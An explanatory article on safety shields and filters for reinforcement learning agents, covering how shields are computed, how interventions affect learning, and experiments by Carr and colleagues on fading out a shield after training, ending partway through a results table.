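# Fading out a safety shield after a reinforcement learning agent has been trained

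## What a safety shield is and why one might remove it

A safety shield is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while another program, a reinforcement learning agent, learns a task by trial and error. When the agent controls a car, a robot arm or a spacecraft, some of the mistakes it makes while learning cause irreversible damage. Most designs leave the shield in place after training, but several research groups have asked whether the agent keeps what it learned when the shield is removed, and how many accidents follow.

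### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, which may be a simulation or the real world. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a drone. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a number, the reward, which is high when the task is going well. An episode runs from a starting state until the drone arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy over many episodes to raise the expected total reward. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process.

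At the start, the agent doesn't know which actions earn reward. It has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and it settles only gradually on those that have worked. The agent can learn to avoid accidents if they carry a large negative reward, but only after it has had some. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when an agent acts on its best current knowledge instead of exploring, it is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

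The problem is harder under partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state. A robot with a short-range camera does not know what is around the corner, and two situations that look the same to it may call for different actions. For example, switching on a light is nearly always useful and harmless, but it is disastrous during a gas leak. The agent therefore has to rely on its past observations, and learning to do this takes much more data.

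### How a shield is computed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. In its simplest form, a shield is a table that lists the actions the agent may take in each situation. An action is listed only if the agent can stay safe after taking it, whatever the environment does next. A shield therefore blocks actions that could make a later crash unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately.

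A shield may have to block a move that would not itself cause a crash. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that moves between cells of a grid, with numbers for the columns and letters for the rows. Cells 5A and 5B are buildings, and a southwest wind can push any move off course towards the northeast. In the part of the model that they work through, the drone can move only north or east. From 4A, just west of a building, going east takes it into 5A, or into 5B if the wind pushes it. Going north may take it to 4B, but the wind may also push it into 5B. A rule that only prevented crashes on the next move would let the drone enter 4A, where neither move is safe. The shield therefore has to act at least one move earlier, for instance at 3A, where going east can take the drone to 4A.

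The algorithm therefore works backwards, starting with the set of crash states. It adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set, and it repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, a term from game theory, because the environment is treated as an opponent. The shield permits exactly the actions that are guaranteed to keep the agent inside this region. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the model, but the model of a realistic environment can be enormous, even after its designer has left out details that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

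How far in advance a shield must act depends on the system. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a 100-litre water tank with an inflow of up to 2 litres a second and a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because, although the tank still has room, six litres could flow in before the valve may be closed again.

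Sometimes no shield can eliminate all risk, because a strong gust or a failed sensor can cause a violation (a breach of the stated safety rule) under any policy. Shields for such cases use a risk threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits actions whose risk does not exceed the threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky actions.

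This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10 per cent, in which one action carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and the other carries none. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could stay within the limit by taking the safe action from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has about a 34 per cent chance of disaster. Violations can therefore occur even with the shield on. A shield of either sort also protects only as well as its model describes the world.

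Under partial observability, the shield must account for every state the agent might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, keep a running list of these states. Their shield permits an action only if, after every observation that could follow, some policy can still reach the goal from every state on the updated list while avoiding all bad states. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

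Shields also differ in when they act. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with a trained policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about it. However, when a post-shield replaces an action, the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent proposed, which affects what the agent learns.

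### Filters for continuous control

A steering angle or a thrust can take infinitely many values, so no table can list the safe ones. Engineers instead use a safety filter, a shield for continuous controls that replaces an unsafe command with a safe one. In aerospace this is usually called run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. A safe state is one from which the car can still stop before the wall. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ is the speed towards it, and the brakes can slow the car by at most one unit of speed per unit of time, the safe states are those with $v^2 \le 2d$. The drone in 4A is in the same situation, except that it has a set of cells where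 the car has a curve.

The older way to keep the system inside the safe set is to switch controllers, a design called the simplex architecture. The main controller runs until its next command would take the system out of the set, and then a backup policy, a simpler controller known to be safe, takes over. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system works this way. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet, and the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Switching is easy to understand and check, but it is abrupt, and repeated switching near the edge of the safe set, called chatter, can wear out the machinery.

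The alternative is to change the command as little as possible. This approach rests on control barrier functions, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built into a form of optimisation that a controller can solve in real time. A barrier function $h$ assigns a number to each state $x$, positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$ under the command $u$, a command is acceptable when

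$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)\;\ge\;-\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the command. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The condition allows $h to fall quickly when the system is far from the edge of the safe set but does not allow it to fall at the edge, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

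For the car, one can take $h = 2d - v^2$. The command $u$ is the acceleration, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and $h$ changes at the rate $-2v(1+u)$. With $\alpha(h) = kh$ for some positive constant $k$, the condition becomes $u \le k(2d-v^2)/(2v) - 1$ whenever the car is moving towards the wall. At the edge of the safe set, the right side is −1 and only full braking satisfies the condition. Further from the edge, the limit rises until every command is allowed. The filter picks the command closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy the condition, so it leaves an acceptable proposal unchanged. The corrections are smooth, but each one requires more computation than a switch does, and finding a suitable $h$ for a complicated machine is difficult.

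### What the agent is told about an intervention

Suppose the agent proposes full throttle near the wall, the filter brakes instead, and the car stops safely, so the agent receives a reward. The training algorithm has to credit some action with that reward, and designers have three basic ways to handle this.

Designers can choose not to tell the agent when the filter changes its action. If the agent proposes full throttle near a wall and the filter stops it safely, the algorithm credits full throttle with the good outcome. This is correct as long as the filter stays on, because proposing full throttle there does lead to a safe stop. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training robots behind a learned filter, works this way. Its task reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts only through the consequences of the filter's corrections.

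The second choice is an intervention penalty, a negative reward given whenever the shield steps in. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use a penalty of 1 on a pendulum-balancing task where a perfect step earns 5. The agent can use this penalty to learn which proposed actions are unsafe without having an accident. How well it learns this presumably depends on the size of the penalty relative to the task reward.

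Lastly, designers can record the corrected action, so that the algorithm attributes the good outcome to braking. This record is accurate, but it gives the agent no evidence about what full throttle would have done. It also poses a problem for on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's choices, because the policy did not choose to brake. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore expect corrected actions to suit off-policy algorithms better, since these can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. They also list the option of combining the penalty with the corrected action.

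A pre-shield avoids the problem of credit because the action the agent chooses is always the one executed. But the agent never tries a forbidden action, so it cannot learn from experience why that action was missing from the list of allowed actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues concluded from this that a post-shield must stay on after training. If the algorithm gives an unsafe proposal the ordinary reward, unsafe proposals may well become part of the best policy. If it punishes the proposal, there is still no guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. This reasoning is sound as far as guarantees go, but experiments are needed to determine how often an agent trained with a penalty would act unsafely without the shield, and whether further training could make this less frequent.

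### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A shield keeps an agent safe during training, within the limits of the shield's model, from the first episode, before the policy has learned anything useful. The same protection applies after training if the shield stays on, but once it is removed, safety depends entirely on what the policy has learned. A training record with no safety violations is poor evidence that the policy is safe by itself, because the agent and the shield produced that record together.

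A shield-off test runs the trained agent with its shield disabled to find out whether the agent depends on it. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the shield to be safe and successful. They run each trained agent with and without the shield and look for a significant drop in reward or success without it. An agent whose shield almost never intervened can still fail this test if those few interventions were critical.

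### Reasons for taking the shield away

The most common reason to remove a working shield is that it forbids too much. A permissive shield forbids as little as safety allows, and the backward computation described above yields one when the model is exact. An over-protective shield also forbids actions that are harmless or worth their risk. Over-protection is hard to avoid because a shield can only permit actions its designer has verified, and, as Krasowski and colleagues note, these are a subset of the safe ones. A model that assumes the worst possible wind makes the shield even more cautious. In a second drone experiment, Könighofer and colleagues trained agents behind shields with different risk thresholds. The shields that tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent let the drone fly between two buildings, while the shield that tolerated no risk made it take a longer route and earn a lower final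 reward. Carr and colleagues add the case where some forbidden states are merely undesirable, and an occasional visit would do no lasting harm.

Needless interventions also irritate human operators. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers provided an off switch, which helped win the pilots' trust.

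*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that training behind a filter need not prevent an agent from finding the best policy that respects the safety constraint. This disputes the common view that shields also limit how good a policy can become. If the proof is right, that objection applies mainly to shields that forbid safe actions.

Another reason to remove a shield is the computation it requires. For every command that the pendulum agent proposes, Hamilton and colleagues' filter simulates the next state and then up to 100 further steps under the backup policy, to check that a rescue would still succeed. A desktop computer can do this easily, but aircraft and spacecraft often carry much weaker processors because of limits on weight and power and the need to withstand vibration and radiation. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a method that filters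 a humanoid robot's actions during training so that the robot can later walk without a filter.

Sometimes a shield cannot run in the field because it needs information that is available only in training. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a filter that needs the robot's exact position, the layout of the scene, and the position and velocity of a person walking nearby. A simulator supplies all of these, but the real robot has only a camera and a speed reading. Yoo and colleagues therefore train a second filter to imitate the first from camera images, so their design still includes a shield. An engineer who cannot build such a substitute has to rely on the policy alone.

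The last reason is more doubtful. Carr and colleagues suggest that an agent without a shield may be easier to analyse formally, since the analyst need only model the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues argue nearly the reverse for aircraft and other machines. They say that a filter is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, because it only has to ensure safety, and that the verification remains valid when the controller changes. Carr and colleagues may be right when the network is small and the shield is elaborate, but a filter looks much easier to verify than a large network that is often retrained.

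### Keeping, loosening, switching off and fading out

An engineer can leave the shield in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of robots that play against each other, presents this as an advantage. Each robot learns strategies during training that avoid needless overrides, and it keeps the same filter in deployment. A milder change than removing the shield is to loosen it, for example by raising the risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient, which gives the agent more freedom while keeping some limit.

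A shield can be switched off all at once or faded out gradually. Carr and colleagues expect a sudden switch-off to cause problems because the agent has come to rely on the shield. It remembers some good decisions but still has to learn to avoid some of the unsafe ones. They propose a fade-out instead, in which the shield applies with a probability $p$ that falls from 1 to 0 while the agent continues to learn. When the shield is absent and the agent does something forbidden, it can receive the negative reward that the shield used to prevent. In their experiment, the fade-out led to far fewer violations than the sudden switch-off, but did not eliminate them.

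The main goal of a fade-out is a policy that, once the shield is gone, avoids on its own what the shield used to prevent. A fade-out tries to achieve this by letting the agent make some of the mistakes the shield would have blocked. That is acceptable in a simulator, or where the mistakes are only inconvenient. Where a single violation would be catastrophic, fading out the shield gives up the protection that was the reason for using one during training.

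## Experiments on learning speed behind a restrictive shield

When reward is rare, a shield often speeds up learning, even though it limits what the agent can try. Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward only at the exit. At first it moves at random, and if it hits a trap after a dozen steps, the episode ends. The robot has learned one thing not to do, but it has received no reward to indicate which of its other moves were good. If a shield keeps it out of the traps, it wanders for longer and sometimes reaches the exit, and the learning algorithm can then reinforce the moves that led there.

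Carr and colleagues call this bootstrapping. The agent succeeds early on because of the shield, and may be able to do without it later. This can work even if the shield is inaccurate and forbids many harmless moves, as long as it leaves open some route to the exit that random moves are likely to find.

### An example with three regions

Carr and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an environment in which the agent's first move takes it into one of three regions. Region A is safe but has no path to the goal. In region B, every path eventually reaches the goal. In region C, the agent can reach the goal but has a small probability of ending up in a bad state. The agent should always enter B, but if it chooses at random, it does so in only a third of its episodes.

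An example with invented numbers shows how long the agent might take to learn that C is worse than B. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, an accident brings a penalty of 1,000, and one visit to C in a hundred ends in an accident, then a visit to C is worth −0.1 on average, against 10 for B. But a random agent has an accident only once in 300 episodes on average, and there is a 72 per cent chance that its first hundred episodes contain none. Until the first accident, C looks as good as B. It may even look better if its paths to the goal are shorter, because the algorithm then needs fewer updates to carry the reward back to the first move. Region A can also look attractive for a while, since nothing bad happens there.

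Carr and colleagues' shield prevents the agent from choosing A or C, so every episode takes place in B. It blocks C because an accident is possible there. It blocks A only because it also requires the goal to remain reachable. A shield that only prevented accidents would let the agent wander around A indefinitely.

The example also shows that such a shield can block the better path. If the penalty were only 10 for an accident and 1 for each step, the agent would do better to take a path through C that saved two steps, which the shield would still forbid.

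### Six tasks with limited sight

To test the idea, Carr and colleagues used six small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the state.

| Task | Goal and reward | Danger | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze (+1,000; each step −1) | Hidden traps (−1,000) | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Drive a rover to the opposite corner (+10) | Collision or empty battery ends the episode | 270 | 6 s |
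| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock (+10) and deliver it (+10) | Dangerous rocks (−10) | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Reach an escape door (+10) | A faster robot | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves (+1,000; each step −1) | The robot escapes (−1,000) | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner (+1,000; each step −1) | Patrolling robots (−1,000) | 5,976 | 167 s |

They computed each shield from the possible transitions alone and used it as a pre-shield. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, but most of their reported results come from REINFORCE, which ran for 5,000 episodes. After each episode, REINFORCE makes the actions in it more or less likely according to the total reward. The other four (DQN, double DQN, PPO and a version of soft actor-critic with memory) learn from batches of steps and ran for 100,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps,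 or 350 in Evade.

The effect is easiest to see in Obstacle before any learning. An agent that moves at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. Behind the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps, well within the limit. Without the shield, 95 per cent of random episodes end with a large negative reward, so REINFORCE has almost only failures to learn from. With the shield, successful episodes occur from the beginning, and REINFORCE learned the task much faster.

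In Avoid, the unshielded agent settled at a total reward of about −100, when the best possible is +991. An agent gets −100 if it survives for 100 steps, at a reward of −1 per step, without reaching the goal. The agent had found a corner that the patrols cannot reach, and it stayed there. Staying earns much more reward than being caught, and an agent that has rarely or never reached the goal has little or no experience from which to learn that leaving can earn more.

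Much of the difficulty comes from the agent seeing only part of the state. When Carr and colleagues showed it the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The choice of algorithm also matters. In Intercept, DQN and double DQN had trouble finding the best policy even with the shield on. Carr and colleagues suggest that these algorithms had too little data, but they mostly kept default settings and used a learning rate of 0.03 throughout, which is high for several of the algorithms. One algorithm's failure is therefore weak evidence about shields.

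A follow-up paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), reports success rates for four of these tasks. During training, 25 per cent of runs succeeded without a shield and 90 per cent with one. After training, the figures were 40 and 95 per cent, presumably with the shield still on. The paper's counts of safety violations without a shield are identical to those in the earlier study, which averaged over six tasks, so the two sets of results are probably not independent.

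The follow-up also tried a cruder shield. It divided the grid into parts, computed a small shield for each, and allowed an action only if every small shield allowed it. With this shield, 75 per cent of runs succeeded during training, fewer than with the single shield, but the final success rate was the same 95 per cent. The cruder shield can also protect agents in grids that are too large to compute a single shield for, and the shielded agents did much better than unshielded ones there too.

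### Comparison with extra information and extra rewards

A shield contains knowledge about the environment, so its benefit might come from that knowledge rather than from restricting the agent's actions. Carr and colleagues tested this with a state estimator, which gives the agent the shield's list of states the agent might be in. The estimator sped up learning. In Obstacle, a shielded agent needed roughly 2,000 episodes to make sense of its observations without the estimator, but learned quickly with it. The estimator helped less than the shield did, however, and it did not prevent accidents, because it describes where the agent may be and not what will happen next.

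In a stricter test, also in Obstacle, an unshielded agent received its observations, the list of possible states and the list of actions the shield would have permitted. It had all the information the shield would have used but was free to ignore it, and it did far worse than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations. An unshielded agent first has to learn what the list of permitted actions means, and it learns this by crashing. The benefit of shielding therefore seems to come mainly from how restricting the agent's actions changes its experience.

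In one Obstacle episode, a DQN agent hit a trap even though it had the relevant information. It could not tell which of several cells it was in, and going south was a good move from some of them but risked a trap from others. The agent estimated the value of going south at 784, slightly more than any other direction, so it went south, did so again on the next step, and hit a trap. When the list of possible cells contained only the riskier ones, the same agent estimated the value of going south at −456. It had learned something about the danger, but the good cells outweighed the risky ones in its first estimate. The shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from some of the possible cells.

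Reward shaping, another common remedy for rare rewards, adds small rewards for progress, such as getting closer to the goal. Carr and colleagues trained agents on shaped rewards and evaluated them on the original ones. The agents learned faster over the first thousand episodes, but their final performance was sometimes worse. Unshielded agents in particular seemed to take more risks, plausibly because the shortest way to a goal may lead past a trap. Adding the shield improved results with either kind of reward and helped more than any other single change.

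### Tasks where the shield barely helps

In Evade the shield made little difference. A random agent reaches the door in about 1 per cent of episodes without the shield and in only 8 per cent with it, so a shielded agent still needs many episodes before it receives any reward. The shield keeps the goal reachable but does not steer the agent towards it. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach the goal, but the proof gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

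The shield also has little effect in Evade. It often permits every action, and when it blocks one, the agent can usually choose another that is just as good, or stop and scan the grid. Many of the blocked moves would very rarely lead to a collision, so an unshielded agent can make them and still end up with an average reward close to that of the shielded agent.

In Refuel, the shield can make results worse. The rover's movements are uncertain, and it can reach the far corner quickly only if it is lucky and risks running out of fuel. The shield sends it back to recharge before that risk arises, so it may need several attempts. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, the shielded rover never arrived, while an unshielded one often reached the corner in under 13 steps. The unshielded rover broke the safety rule by risking running out of fuel, but earned more reward. With longer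 episodes, the shielded rover had time for more attempts, and the disadvantage disappeared.

### Two tasks from a 2026 toolkit

Limited sight made Carr and colleagues' tasks very hard, so their results leave open whether shields also speed up learning without partial observability. Pranger and Könighofer report two experiments in which the agent's sight is not the obstacle. They wrote a software library that automatically computes shields for grid worlds, and compared PPO behind a pre-shield with ordinary PPO, averaging five runs for each setting.

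In Pranger and Könighofer's cliff task, the agent has to reach a goal across slippery tiles next to lava, where it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding in the direction of the slope. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. They tried shields with risk thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which in effect made the agent keep some distance from the lava. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent took longer to learn the task and also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

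The other task was harder. The agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and it lost 0.01 reward with every step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

This shield was probably over-protective, because Pranger and Könighofer computed it assuming that the opponent always makes the worst move for the agent, while the opponent in their example follows a fixed patrol route. The shield still helped a great deal. The shields stayed on throughout, so these experiments don't show whether the agent had learned to avoid the opponent by itself.

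### Why penalties teach more slowly

Without a shield, an agent has to find out which actions are forbidden by trying them. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, prove how expensive this can be. In their model each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, an episode has $H$ steps, and a forbidden action ends the episode. They measure regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew from the start which actions were forbidden. For some environments, the expected regret of any learning algorithm after $T$ episodes is, in the worst case, at least

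$$\frac{H}{4}\,\min\{T,\;d-1\},$$

where $d$ is roughly the number of independent facts the agent has to discover about what is forbidden. The proof uses a room with many doors, only one of which is safe. The agent can only guess, and each wrong guess costs it a whole episode's reward. With 100 steps per episode and 41 unknown facts, the loss is at least 1,000 after 40 episodes, as much as ten perfect episodes would earn. A correct shield avoids this loss entirely. The bound describes a worst case, and many environments are easier.

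Real agents may do considerably worse than this bound, because they usually learn about forbidden actions through penalties. Reboul and colleagues argue that a penalty mixes a definite fact (this action is forbidden here) with a reward signal that is often noisy, so the algorithm needs many attempts to learn what it could have learned from one.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem, in which learning that an action is bad in one place makes the agent avoid it where it is needed. For example, in a long corridor with a staircase at the end, the action "descend" is useless until the agent reaches the staircase, so training makes it less likely in the corridor. The policy is a single neural network, and its input at the staircase is much like its input in the corridor, so "descend"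 also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has ever been there. When the agent does reach the staircase, it almost never tries to descend.

They prove this for a simplified policy that scores each action by a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Let $a$ be an action that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in an unvisited state $s^*$. If all $n$ actions start out equally likely, then after $T$ training steps

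$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\;\le\;\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},\qquad K_T=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}\eta\,\phi(s^*)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[c_\tau(s)\,\phi(s)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_T(a\mid s^*)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in $s^*$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\phi(s)$ is the feature vector of $s$. The weight $c_\tau(s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in a visited state $s$, multiplied by how much worse $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. The sum $K_T$ grows at every step as long as $s^*$ shares enough features with the visited states, and the probability of the needed action shrinks exponentially as $K_T$ grows. Rewarding the agent for behaving randomly keeps this probability from falling to zero but does not prevent the decline.

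Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern. In Craftax, an exploration game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase began at about 2.3 per cent and fell below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1 per cent for over 100 million frames. When Zabounidis and colleagues masked the invalid actions, as a pre-shield does, the probability stayed between about 50 and 100 per cent.

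Masking made much less difference to the final results. With the strongest network, the agent's average score in Craftax was 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agent scored slightly higher. The mask mainly shortened training. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a simpler game where the agent must open doors and the best score is about 1.0, the same network needed 63 per cent of the training budget to reach that score with the mask and 84 per cent without it.

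Many of the invalid actions in these games do nothing, whereas the actions a safety shield blocks are dangerous. The proof covers both, since it requires only that an invalid action be worse than the best valid one. The proof also suggests a drawback of the intervention penalty. An agent penalised for steering left near a wall may become less likely to steer left on open ground, where doing so is harmless and perhaps necessary. A pre-shield avoids this problem, but nothing in training then teaches the network where an action is valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from agents trained with it, the agents' score in Craftax fell to −0.9.

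### When a cautious shield hides the best route

An agent behind a fixed shield cannot discover a better route that the shield forbids. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that is meant to become less cautious over time. The shield is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates from the agent's experience. At first the estimates are wide ranges. If an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20, a cautious shield blocks the action.

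The agent then gathers no data about the blocked action, so the range never narrows. Brorholt and colleagues compared agents whose occasional random moves could be any action, including forbidden ones, with agents whose random moves had to be permitted actions. The restricted agents eventually stopped looking for other routes once the shield had found an acceptable one. That route was good enough in some of the five test environments, but in two the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones.

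Excessive caution can even reduce safety. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, so the shield had good data on it and rated it safer than the alternatives, for which it had little data. The shield then kept the agent on this route, even though a safer one may have existed.

A shield sometimes blocks a route with a higher reward for good reason. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into an unsafe state. With a shield that checked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the more rewarding road, received an average reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1 per cent of episodes. When the shield checked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and had no accidents, but its average reward fell to 5.12. Which result is better depends on how serious an accident is.

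A task near a gravity well shows over-protection more clearly. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 and had accidents in 4.5 per cent of episodes. With a shield that had to learn the probabilities, the extra caution reduced the reward by more than half, to 8.27, and the accident rate barely fell, to about 4 per cent.

An over-protective shield is therefore most useful early in training, when accidents and dead ends would otherwise end most episodes and random moves among the permitted actions still reach the goal reasonably often. A designer can check both conditions before training by running a random agent with and without the shield. This test doesn't show whether the shield forbids the best route, which the agent can only discover by trying forbidden actions. Brorholt and colleagues allow this from the start, through random moves that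 make up 5 per cent of the agent's choices, while Carr and colleagues wait until the agent has learned the basics and then fade the shield out.

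## The experiment comparing sudden and gradual removal

Carr and colleagues tested the fade-out on the same six grid tasks they had used to measure learning speed. They trained agents in four ways: without a shield, with the shield on throughout, with a sudden switch-off after 1,000 episodes, and with a fade-out that began at the same point. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, so an agent whose shield was suddenly switched off still had 4,000 episodes to correct its mistakes. The sudden switch-off was therefore a milder test than disabling the shield of a finished agent, which no longer learns.

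### The procedure

In outline, the fade-out runs as follows:

1. Train the agent for 1,000 episodes with the shield blocking every forbidden action.
2. Set $p$ to 1.
3. Run an episode, applying the shield with probability $p$. Whenever the shield is absent, the agent may choose any action and receives whatever reward or penalty follows.
4. Update the policy.
5. Lower $p$ by an amount $\alpha$, stopping at 0.
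6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the agent has completed 5,000 episodes.

For a sudden switch-off, $p$ drops to 0 in step 2 and stays there.

Applying the shield means setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scaling up the rest. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the agent's own policy picks action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $S(s,a)$ be 1 if the shield permits the action and 0 if it does not. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines the shielded policy as

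$$\pi^{S}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a')},$$

with a default policy taking over if the shield permits nothing. If a random draw decides at each step whether the shield applies, the agent acts according to the mixture $p\,\pi^{S}+(1-p)\,\pi$. A forbidden action then has probability $(1-p)\,\pi(a\mid s)$.

Carr and colleagues do not say whether they made this draw at every step or once per episode, and the choice affects the accident rate. If an episode has ten dangerous moments, and the agent's own policy makes a fatal move 20 per cent of the time at each, 89 per cent of such episodes end in an accident without a shield. At $p=0.9$, one draw per episode reduces this to 8.9 per cent, but a draw at every step reduces it only to 18 per cent, because the shield could be absent at any of the ten moments. With a draw at every step, the shield may also come back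 on too late to be of much use, because a single unshielded move can take the agent to a place from which no action is safe, like the drone's cell 4A.

### What the agent learns while the shield is partly on

Suppose an agent has trained behind a shield that always blocked a step south from one square towards a trap, and its own policy would still take that step 20 per cent of the time. If the shield were switched off suddenly, the agent would go south on 20 per cent of its visits to that square from the first episode. With gradual removal, it goes south on only about 2 per cent of its visits when $p=0.9$. Some of these steps end in the trap, the agent receives the penalty, and the update makes the step less likely. If the policy chooses south only 2 per cent of the time by the time $p$ is 0.5, the agent goes south on 1 per cent of its visits, even though the shield is absent half the time.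 Most episodes still end at the goal, so the agent also keeps practising the route that earns the reward.

Gradual removal works only if the agent's tendency to choose unsafe actions falls about as fast as the shield's protection does. The agent learns to avoid those actions, but almost all of this learning happens while the shield is off. If the shield fades faster than the agent can learn, the effect is the same as removing it suddenly.

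The agent also learns which moves lower its reward, and these may differ from the moves the shield forbids. Carr and colleagues write that agents "can learn to mimic the shield" as it fades. That is plausible in Obstacle, where the penalty for a trap is 1,000. But their appendix lists no penalty for an accident in Refuel or Evade, so an agent that collides loses only its chance of earning 10. Many of the blocked moves in Evade are nearly harmless, so an agent could make one a hundred times during a fade-out without harm and come to prefer it.

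### How quickly the shield fades

Carr and colleagues describe the schedule only as reducing $p$ from 1 to 0 "by learning rate α". Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a value for this $\alpha$ or says how often $p$ drops, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the schedule. The appendix does list a learning rate of 0.03 for REINFORCE. If that is the $\alpha$ they mean and $p$ drops after every episode, the shield is gone after 34 episodes, and by then the agent has had the equivalent of only 17 unshielded episodes. If $p$ instead drops only at each evaluation, every 100 episodes, the fade lasts 3,400 episodes and leaves 600 for training without a shield.

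An earlier version of the study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, adds to the uncertainty because it describes the fade-out in two inconsistent ways. In its method section, once the shield is off, the agent receives an immediate negative reward for every action the shield would have forbidden, and this penalty shrinks over time. The results section instead describes the falling probability $p$, which is absent from the method section. The published paper keeps only the probability. Under the penalty scheme, the agent would learn from every forbidden action, including those that happened to end well, whereas with a falling probability alone it learns only from those that end badly.

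A schedule can be stated briefly. For example, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) gives one for phasing a shield in rather than out. In one of its environments, the shield is off for the first 20 episodes, on in every other episode until episode 30, and always on after that.

Changing the shield during training also complicates convergence proofs. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary Markov decision process also converge with a shield, as long as the shield stays fixed. A fixed shield and its environment together form another Markov decision process, so the usual proofs apply. During a fade-out, this combined process keeps changing until $p$ reaches 0. The agent is then an ordinary unshielded learner with a good starting policy, and any convergence proof that applies to it does not cover accidents during learning.

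### The violation counts

Carr and colleagues report the following averages over the six tasks, all for REINFORCE.

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
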